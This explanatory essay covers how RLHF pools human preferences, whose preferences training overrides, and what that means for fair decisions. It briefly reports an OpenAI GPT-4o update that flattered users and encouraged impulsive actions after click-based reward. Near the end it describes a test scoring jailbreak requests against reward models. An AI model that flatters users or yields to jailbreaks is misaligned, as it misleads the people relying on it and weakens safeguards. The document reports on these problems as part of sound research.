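# Diverse human preferences and the fairness of decisions made with language models

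## How human feedback reaches decisions, and the argument for reflecting diverse preferences

Companies train large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to requests, partly on human judgments. People compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they chose. These models now contribute to decisions, including whether to carry out a user's request and what people do in their private lives when they follow a model's advice. Because people disagree about which answers are better, it matters whose judgments shape a model and whether decisions made with its help are fair to people who would have judged differently.

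Many researchers think a model should reflect the full variety of preferences in the population. This view depends on several separate claims, some about how training works and some about what fairness requires.

### What a decision made with a language model is

A language model can take part in a decision in four ways. It can make the decision itself, with its output taking effect without anyone's approval. It can rank a set of options. It can recommend one option, which a person then accepts or rejects. Or it can give advice that a person acts on.

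A language model makes a decision whenever it helps with a request or refuses it, since normally no person reviews the choice first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the two models and the company's tests of them, includes results on this choice. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

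In January 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude ranks possible responses to a request and that the company can use these rankings to train later models.

Language models also make recommendations. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs for a person to review. More is at stake for individuals in academic publishing, where a reviewer's report helps decide whether a conference accepts a paper. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that language models had written or significantly modified a substantial proportion of the reviews at machine learning conferences.

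Advice is harder to observe, because people make the decision outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much of a year earlier. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* on his blog.

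Most of these examples concern the person using the model. Much of the strength of the argument for diverse preferences comes from cases where the output affects someone other than the user, such as a job applicant. Hiring is the best-known setting, and automated screening of applicants has led to a lawsuit against the software company Workday.

### Human feedback training in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers score well on a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer a single number meant to measure how much people prefer it. The procedure starts with a model already trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. Xiao and colleagues divide the rest of the procedure into three steps.

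In the first step, imitation, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. At OpenAI, people or existing models write these examples. The trained model can answer questions competently and is the starting point for the remaining steps.

**Step 2: comparison.** The starting model produces pairs of answers to the same request, and raters, the people whose judgments the developer collects, choose the one they prefer. In an example that Xiao and colleagues use, the request is to suggest a drink and the two answers are coffee and tea. The developer then fits a reward model to the choices. Fitting requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, then

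P(a is preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose coffee over tea. The formula reproduces this split when coffee's score exceeds tea's by the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. With thousands of requests and answers, the developer cannot solve for each gap separately, so an algorithm searches for the scoring function that makes the whole set of recorded choices most probable.

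The formula has no term for who made a comparison, so every rater's choice counts as evidence about a single scale of scores. For this reason, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as implicitly assuming that individuals have the same preferences.

**Step 3: optimisation.** The model now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer pursued the score alone, the model would learn to exploit errors in the reward model. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

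maximise: average of r(answer) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Here it is the logarithm of the trained model's probability for an answer minus the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the same answer, averaged over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β, which is greater than zero, sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the starting model. Some papers, including that of Liu and colleagues, write τ instead of β.

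The drinks example shows what β does. Suppose the starting model suggests coffee and tea equally often, and a change would make it suggest coffee 90% of the time. With a score gap of 0.85, the change raises the average reward by about 0.34, and the divergence from the starting model is about 0.37. If β is 1, the penalty exceeds the gain, so the change is not worth making. If β is 0.1, the penalty falls to about 0.04, well below the gain, so the change is worth making even though only 70% of the raters preferred coffee. Liu and colleagues note that developers typically set β low.

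Some methods reach a similar result in fewer steps. Direct preference optimisation, for example, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. Business customers can do something similar. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains how to adjust a Gemini model with a file of requests, each paired with a preferred and a dispreferred answer.

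### Written principles and AI feedback

The three steps describe the method as researchers usually analyse it. The methods the large companies have disclosed since 2025 are more mixed, which limits how much of a model's behaviour anyone can trace to raters.

Anthropic has gone furthest in centring training on a written document. Its constitution for Claude, published on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*), describes the values and conduct that the company wants from the model. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training and treats it as the final authority, with which all other training should be consistent. Claude also uses it to produce training material: conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers in line with its values, and the rankings of answers mentioned above. These rankings serve the same purpose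 as a rater's comparisons, but a model makes them by consulting principles that a company wrote.

Human raters still take part in the process. The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes later-stage training aimed at the constitution's values. Its next section describes crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, uses nearly identical wording. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the November system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between that card's summary of training and those in earlier cards.

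OpenAI combines many reward signals when it updates ChatGPT. According to its 2025 account of the process, these signals try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they agree with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text to it directly and that a broad group of staff approves the final changes. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it, but says that no single method teaches all the behaviour it describes.

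The 2025 account also shows what can happen when the balance between signals shifts. That April, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that included, among other changes, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a small trial before release, users had seemed to like the new version, while some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off. Human feedback can therefore change a widely used model quickly and visibly, but how much depends on weights that the company sets, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for them.

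Google has disclosed less about its methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for later-stage training, along with example instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Google (2026) gives the same description in a summary of Gemini's training data.

These disclosures indicate that people's comparisons still help to train leading models in 2026, alongside written principles, judgments by other models and tests of correctness. Outsiders cannot work out the proportions from the published descriptions. When a model's decision seems to favour one group's outlook, the source could be the raters, the people who wrote the principles, the model that applied those principles, or the text used in the first stage of training.

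### Raters, users, decision subjects and the wider public

Discussions of "human preferences" often fail to distinguish between four parties who may want different things. To see the difference, suppose a recruiter asks a language model to compare applications for a nursing post.

The **raters** are the people whose comparisons were used in training. Anthropic finds its crowd workers through data work platforms, and these workers may have no connection to nursing or to the hospital's country. They gave opinions about which answers read better, perhaps in conversations that had nothing to do with jobs.

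The **user** is the recruiter, who wants a quick and defensible shortlist. Users can also become raters, since developers may use thumbs-up clicks in later training. An employer that tunes a model on its own comparisons puts its preferences directly into the system.

The **decision subjects** are the people the decision is about, in this case the applicants. They may want the model to give weight to experience gained abroad, or to overlook a gap in employment. None of the three training steps collects preferences from people in their role as applicants, so an applicant's views influence the model only if some rater happens to share them.

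The **wider public** includes patients, taxpayers and everyone else with a stake in how hospitals hire. OpenAI invites public comments on the Model Spec and says it has changed the document in response, so members of the public may be able to influence the written principles without comparing pairs of answers.

It is easy to treat one group's preferences as if they were another's. Liu and colleagues describe the usual reasoning behind reward models, which is that a high score means raters relatively prefer the answer, and that the raters are "presumably representing the broader human population". Much depends on that assumption. A sample of raters could match the public in age, sex and nationality and still provide little information about what applicants for nursing posts want from a hiring process. Satisfying the user is not enough either, because a recruiter and an applicant can have opposed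 interests in the same answer.

### The argument in premises

Liu and colleagues open their paper by claiming that when language models help to make decisions, alignment with people's varied preferences is "critical for ensuring fairness and informed outcomes". A year earlier, Xiao and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had similarly called accurate alignment with human preferences crucial for decision-making that is fair, economically sound and statistically efficient.

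Their example is a restaurant chain that must choose between adding a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish to its menu. The right choice may depend on whether customers favour the vegan dish by 90% to 10% or the meat dish by 80% to 20%. A model that misjudges these proportions could give the chain bad business advice. It could also treat the customers who prefer the other dish as if they hardly existed.

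Both papers are mainly mathematical, and the claim about decisions serves as their motivation. Spelled out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Human feedback shapes language models that take part in decisions.
2. People's preferences about what those models should say differ systematically, between groups and not only from one moment to the next.
3. Standard training can override the preferences of the smaller side.
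4. Overriding them is unfair.
5. Overriding them also makes decisions less informed, because it hides how opinion is divided.

Therefore, developers should align language models with the whole spread of human preferences.

The second premise is that disagreement between raters reflects real differences rather than carelessness. If it were only noise, it would make sense to average it away. Xiao and colleagues attribute the differences to cultural background, personal experience and context, and they cite earlier studies in which trained raters disagreed with one another or with researchers in 23% and 37% of cases. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, also hold that disagreements are often substantive.

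The third premise covers two mechanisms. First, the reward model, as Shapira and colleagues put it, compresses many judgments into "a single majoritarian compromise". Second, the optimisation that follows can push a model towards the majority's preferred answer even when the reward model correctly represents the division of opinion. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the trained model almost always gives the answer that the majority prefers.

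Xiao and colleagues want a model's answers to follow the proportions of preference that the reward model has learned. If people split 70% to 30%, the answers should split in roughly the same way. Liu and colleagues prove a result about a weaker property, that the model gives at least two different answers with positive probability. A model could have this property and still give the minority's answer far less often than the minority's share would suggest. Liu and colleagues also see the danger as greatest where a request calls for an opinion rather than an objective fact. Few people would want a model's answers about the boiling point of water to vary with people's preferences.

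The argument is also missing a step. Even if overriding a preference is sometimes unfair, it does not follow that every preference should influence decisions. If every preference should, then so should a rater's preference for shortlists without foreign names.

The argument also involves different people at different steps. Training directly overrides preferences that raters expressed about answers. The unfairness most people associate with hiring or lending, however, affects the people being assessed, and the loss of information affects whoever uses the model to decide. An applicant may receive a biased assessment even if many raters belonged to their group, or a fair one even if none did. The argument therefore holds only if the balance of opinion among raters is connected to how the people being assessed are treated.

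## Which groups differ, and whose preferences can be overridden

The second premise of the argument is that preferences differ systematically between groups. Pooling combines many raters' comparisons into one reward model without recording who made them. A group loses nothing from this if it wants what everyone else wants. If it wants something different, whether its preferences are overridden depends partly on its size and partly on who else agrees with it.

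### Small groups and badly served groups

A statistical minority is a group that supplies a small share of the population or of the feedback. A reward minority is the group whose preferences the trained model serves worst, whatever its size. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) use both terms in *SharedRep-RLHF*, a paper on training methods. In one of their experiments, on film reviews, most raters want positive reviews and a smaller group wants concise ones. The smaller group is also the worse served in that experiment, but a group can be one kind of minority without being the other.

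Suppose a city council trains an advice service on comparisons from 100 residents, who choose between a full and a short answer to a question about parking permits.

| Group | Raters | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 45 | Full |
| Shift workers | 30 | Short |
| Recent immigrants | 25 | Short |

The short answer wins by 55 to 45. If training leads the model to give it almost every time, the pensioners become the reward minority even though they are the largest group. The immigrants, the smallest group, get the answer they want because the shift workers agree with them. The groups may align differently on another request. If only the immigrants want official abbreviations spelled out, they lose by 75 to 25 and are a minority in both size and reward.

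A group's size still matters, because a developer with few comparisons from a group has little evidence of what its members want. Mukherjee and colleagues found that even a method designed to help the worst-served group served that group poorly when its members supplied less than about a fifth of the feedback. A group's share of the feedback can also be much lower than its share of the people a model affects.

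### What 1,500 people asked for

Much of the evidence on differing preferences comes from PRISM, a dataset that researchers collected in 2023 from 1,500 people across 75 countries. Participants described in their own words how they wanted a language model to behave, then talked with several models and rated the answers. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and matched the British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

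Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, used the written descriptions, which average 40 words, to record the values each person requested or rejected. Respondents most often asked for truthfulness (49%). No other value reached 25%, with friendly, supportive help at 23% and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

Respondents wrote down what came to mind and, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, may have left out qualities they took for granted, so these figures do not mean that half of them were indifferent to truth. Differences in what people meant by the same word, and values that some respondents requested and others rejected, are better evidence of disagreement.

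Most of those who wanted truthfulness just asked for facts or accuracy. Among those who said more, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to see every side and form their own opinion, and some wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect. A model that answered a question about immigration and crime by reporting the expert consensus would satisfy people who trust experts, but its answer could look like censorship to people who want unpopular views aired.

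Respondents disagreed about human-like behaviour. Of the 15% who mentioned it, 57% wanted it, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Safety restrictions came up in 11% of the descriptions, and 65% of those respondents supported them while 23% opposed them. Some of these conflicts are less sharp than they appear, because respondents often attached conditions, such as that a model should not sound human unless the user asks for it. A rater who chooses between two answers cannot express such a condition.

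All of these percentages depend on one person's judgment of what each description meant. As a check, a second coder independently coded a tenth of the descriptions. The two agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that coded the whole set also agreed moderately with the first coder, at 0.51. The two human coders interpreted some categories differently, including friendly help and customisation, so the smaller percentages are approximate. Truthfulness's first place is much more certain because it leads by 26 points.

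People's general preferences appear to be stable, though any single comparison of conversations contains a good deal of noise. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 returned. When they saw what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though most now used language models far more often. But when participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods produced the same favourite in only 68.8% of trials.

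### Race and gender

Open answers show that people differ, but they are a weak basis for comparing groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings to make that comparison. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. Every request was about gender. The answers came from a small model without safety filtering, which was sometimes given an instruction such as to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy. All participants rated answers from the same pool, so differences between groups are unlikely to come from the topics they saw.

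Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Conservatives rated them 27% to 28% higher on those two qualities than liberals did, and people in their fifties found them 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. These percentages are estimates from a regression that adjusts for participants' other characteristics, not differences in points on the five-point scale. Not every characteristic mattered for every quality. On toxicity, for example, Ali and colleagues found a significant difference by gender but none by age, politics or ethnicity.

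The researchers then tested whether such differences carry over into a trained model. For each pair of groups, they trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from each group, and repeated this with seven starting models. Models trained on women's feedback wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's. Answers showed more emotional awareness when models were trained on feedback from liberals rather than conservatives, and from White rather than Black participants. The gaps were between 3 and 5 percentage points.

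The experiment shows that a model's behaviour depends on who supplies the feedback, even when the requests stay the same. It does not show that some groups give better feedback. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the results, so "more emotional awareness" means more of it by that model's standard. Its grades agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but Ali and colleagues do not report whether Black participants would have graded the answers the same way.

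The same team compared ways of handling disagreement. Raters of the same answer gave different scores in 85.3% of cases, counting even one-point differences. The team trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much toxicity fell compared with a model without this training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
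| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rating per answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

The table supports the first half of that inference better than the second. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges dissenters and everyone else into one number. Unlike a majority vote, it preserves how far opinion leaned towards or away from calling an answer toxic. Another of the team's experiments also suggests that this information matters, since five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than yes-or-no ratings. Lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves a minority well, because a group that objects to heavy-handed moderation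 might like the less toxic model least.

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities. Every request was about gender, so the gap between men and women may be larger or smaller on other subjects.

### Nations, cultures and languages

Developers usually offer the same model in many countries, but the people who rate its safety tend to come from a few. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from, and found eight. In six of these, a rater's cultural zone helped predict safety ratings even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

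To find out what a developer would miss by leaving a culture out, they divided countries into four quadrants, based on whether their values were more traditional or secular and whether they emphasized survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, around 10% of items qualified. One was an angry post about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

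Thirteen people are too few to establish how two large parts of the world feel about a post, and the method accepts as few as three raters from a quadrant. When the researchers required stronger evidence for each item, the share fell to about 3%. They describe the result as a rough estimate. Even at the lower figure, a developer who relied on raters from the other quadrants would label some material safe without learning that people elsewhere object to it.

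Preferences in PRISM also differ by region. Nordic respondents were 19 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to ask for customisation, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these results as hypotheses for others to test and have no explanation for most of them.

There is less evidence on language communities. All PRISM participants spoke English, so the dataset contains nothing from people who can use a model only in Yoruba or Vietnamese. Ali and colleagues translated their material into German, but German is not a neglected language.

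### Politics, religion and income

Research on whose opinions language models reflect usually starts with OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues published in 2023. They took multiple-choice questions on subjects from science to personal relationships from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans, and compared language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models of the time matched some groups much better than others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, summarises the finding as a closer fit with liberal and educated people.

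Developers have long since replaced those models, and later measurements show a less clear pattern. Elle (2025) tested seven openly available reward models on OpinionQA's questions in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into proportions, much as the Bradley-Terry formula does, and measured how closely they matched the proportions of each group that had chosen each answer.

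The reward models best fit people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The seven models ranked income groups in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means identical orders. For ethnic groups the correlation was only 0.3, so one model could fit a group well while another fit it poorly.

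People on low incomes are therefore not always the reward minority, at least on survey opinions. But these reward models date from around 2023 and are not the ones that large companies use today. A reward model can also match people's opinions without meeting their needs. For example, a student from a poor family may want an answer about paying for college to mention grants that most other students cannot get. Few datasets would let anyone study such needs, since only one of the eight that Saakyan and colleagues examined recorded the raters' socio-economic status.

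Age seems to matter more than politics when people choose between models in conversation. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models on subjects of their own choosing. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

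The groups also agreed a good deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the overall winner with a probability of 95.6%, and it came first in every older group, so measurable differences in preferences don't always lead groups to want different models.

There is little evidence about religious minorities. The post about the Catholic Church suggests that religion can shape what people consider offensive, and one PRISM respondent wanted answers in line with their religious views. But only five of the 1,500 descriptions included a request that the coders classed as devoutness. Someone who follows a minority religion may want a model to handle a few subjects in a particular way and otherwise want what everyone wants. A short description of how the model should generally behave is unlikely to reveal that.

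### People whom the usual categories miss

These measurements hardly cover disabled people. PRISM recorded nine characteristics of its participants, including marital status and English proficiency, but not disability. Saakyan and colleagues also don't list disability among the rater characteristics for their eight datasets. Elle used a test that covers stereotypes about disability, but it measures how models portray disabled people, not what disabled people want from them. A blind person who uses a screen reader may prefer plain paragraphs to tables, for example, but researchers cannot tell from these datasets whether training overrides that preference.

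Some people belong to several small groups at once. Gârbacea describes a user with minority preferences on formality, detail and communication style, who therefore gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three respects. If 70% of people hold the majority preference on each of three unrelated matters, a model that always follows the majority fully suits only 34% of people (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and gives about 3% the opposite of what they want on all three.

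Combinations of race, age and nationality are harder to study because each one contains few raters. Petrova and colleagues estimate separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics and add them up, which assumes that being older has the same effect in every ethnic group. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the effects of demographics vary between cultural zones and found clear evidence of this in only one of eight datasets. That dataset was the largest and the only one to balance age and gender within each zone, so the others may have been too small or unbalanced to show the effect.

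Other groups share a need or a taste that no census category records, such as people who want a model to sound human. *HumT DumT* (2025), a paper on human-like language in models, used PRISM to study this taste and reports no significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Participants tended to choose the less human-like answer, but among people who raised the subject in writing, more wanted human-like behaviour than rejected it. So which side counts as the minority may depend on whether a developer collects statements or choices.

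*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) is a larger test, with questions drawn from 6,919 Reddit communities, many of which formed around a shared interest. In one task, models had to use a community's profile to pick the reply its members would favour, usually from about four options. The best of 17 models was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was markedly lower for communities with few subscribers. Reddit upvotes are an imperfect measure of what people want from a language model, but the pattern fits the expectation that models are worst at predicting the preferences of small groups.

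The last kind of group consists of people who supplied no feedback. Their comparisons are absent from the reward model's training data, rather than outweighed by those of other raters. PRISM drew on crowdworkers who had internet access, spoke English and were mostly from Western countries. In one of the eight safety datasets, 97% of the raters came from a single cultural zone. Many decision subjects, such as the job applicants in the nursing example, also supplied no feedback.

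Recruiting more varied raters helps only if the answers they compare differ enough, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found the answers in PRISM too alike for models to learn some differences in values. A language model could instead play the missing people, but current models do this poorly, so developers who rely on them risk misrepresenting the absent groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a test in which six models, including GPT-6 Sol, answered the paper's own eight-question survey as people with specified demographics. Across 110 comparisons between groups, the models got the direction of the real difference right between 29 and 51 times. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their returning participants, using each person's own profile, and judge the conversations that person had judged. It identified the person's favourite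 in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

### How much a group label explains

Women, conservatives and Nigerians disagree among themselves, so a model that treated each person as a typical member of a group would be stereotyping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring what an individual thinks from the average of a group.

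The measurements give this objection considerable support. In the eight safety datasets, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for an average of about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural zone alone accounted for about the same. For ratings of sexism, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 8%. That paper also grouped raters by how they had rated, and the resulting clusters had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Ali and colleagues found only limited agreement on toxicity within each of their groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

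How much a demographic label explains also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports strong effects of age on ratings of toxic comments and of conversations between doctors and patients, but weak demographic effects in a dataset on chatbot safety. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) finds demographics useful for predicting answers to political surveys, as expected when they include party affiliation. But it also finds that clusters based on people's values predict ratings better than the best demographic grouping.

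Group membership can explain little of the variation in people's preferences and still affect which preferences a model learns. Suppose 55% of one group prefer coffee and 45% prefer tea, and the proportions are reversed in a second group of equal size. The variance in preference over the whole population is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.05 from the overall average, so the difference between groups contributes 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variation, and anyone who used it to guess a person's preferred drink would be wrong 45% of the time. Yet a model trained on feedback from only one group would favour coffee if that were the first group and tea if it were the second.

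Labels are thus more useful for checking a model than for predicting what a person wants. A developer can test whether a model serves older users worse than younger ones without assuming that all older users want the same thing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep recognisable social categories for audits and learn further differences within each category from people's behaviour. Such audits can cover only the categories recorded in the data, which leaves out disabled people in most of the datasets above.

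Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a model uses personal information directly. Their 530 participants compared four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version, and the second received a description of the participant, either demographics alone or a fuller profile. The researchers trained the third on the pooled PRISM ratings and the fourth on the same ratings with an adjustment for each individual.

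| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Individually adjusted | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled PRISM ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

The model was less popular when it was given a description of the participant than when it was told nothing. Much of the drop came from shorter answers, so the result does not prove that people disliked the tailoring itself. But it does not support the idea that developers can satisfy people by telling a model their age and gender.

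The small gap between the top two versions is harder to reconcile with the argument that developers must attend to deep differences between people's preferences. Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of raters, and adjusting for the individual added only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. If the differences were that deep, individual adjustment might have helped more. But the method may have had too few ratings per person to learn from, and participants were judging short conversations, in which longer and more flattering answers tended to win. The results are also averages over all participants, so a pooled model could please most people and still serve a few badly.

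## What is lost when many people's comparisons become one score

Pooling hurts a group most when its members badly need something that everyone else would mildly prefer to do without. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer answers about other things, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The well-off students get slightly better answers, while the poorer ones miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

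### A strong need against a mild preference

The paper suggests that 80% of users might be well off, but it gives no figures for how much anyone gains or loses. The benefits in this table are illustrative.

| Group | Share of users | Benefit from grant information | Benefit from other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 20% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average over all users | | 0.18 | 0.08 |

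If all users choose the answer that benefits them more, the answer with grant information loses 80 to 20 and gets the lower score, even though it would produce more than twice as much benefit overall as the other answer.

The reward model fits the comparisons correctly, but they don't show how much each student gains. They would be the same if the poor students gained 0.3 instead of 0.9, and then leaving out the grant would be slightly better on average (0.08 against 0.06). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only pooled comparisons, however many, can always rank answers by their average benefit, because populations with different needs can make identical choices.

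The example assumes that everyone gets the same answer. If students mentioned their family's income when they asked, a reward model could learn to score grant information highly for some requests but not others. The example also assumes that one person's 0.9 and another's 0.1 are on the same scale, which is hard to establish for real people. A strong preference does not always deserve more weight, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whichever part of the population has the most extreme preferences.

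### Pooled training as a voting rule

When raters compare only two answers, the pooled score favours whichever one the majority prefers. With three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it is preferred to the others on average:

Borda count of a = average, over all answers b, of P(a is preferred to b)

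When the developer fits the scores to the data as well as possible, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same number of wins for each answer as the data contain. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most wins must have the highest scores.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins against each of the others. The last column adds up each answer's wins, which ranks the answers in the same order as averaging would.

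| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other option in pairwise comparisons. But B has the highest Borda score, so training favours B, which is the first choice of the 40% and the second choice of the 60%. Liu and colleagues use the same case, with five raters, to show that standard training does not always select the Condorcet winner. Pooling can therefore override a majority too, so a reward model is not simply the majoritarian compromise that Shapira and colleagues describe.

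B may well be the better result. If each rater gains 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and nothing from their third, the average benefit is 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A. But if the 60% care almost only about A and gain just 0.1 from B, B's average falls to 0.46 and A is better.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Each person's benefit from an answer is the population's average benefit plus that person's deviation from it. The rankings match if, roughly, these deviations are distributed the same way for every answer and are independent between answers. The college example breaks this condition because the benefit of grant information varies far more between students than the benefit of other content does.

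#### How often raters see each answer

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random from all the answers. The last assumption is unrealistic when a language model writes the answers, since it writes some far more often than others.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses a more general case, in which the developer draws the two answers independently but draws some answers more often than others. Each answer's score then weights its opponents by how often they are drawn. In the 60–40 example, B finishes ahead of A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn, and below that level A wins. With the same preferences, whether the trained model favours A or B therefore depends on how often raters see C, which is nobody's first choice.

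Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% who favour A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the scores would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to coordinate like this, but an organised group of users whose clicks are used in training might have more.

#### A test on real comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves. They tested the models on jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a language model into giving harmful help. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one.

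| Comparisons used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

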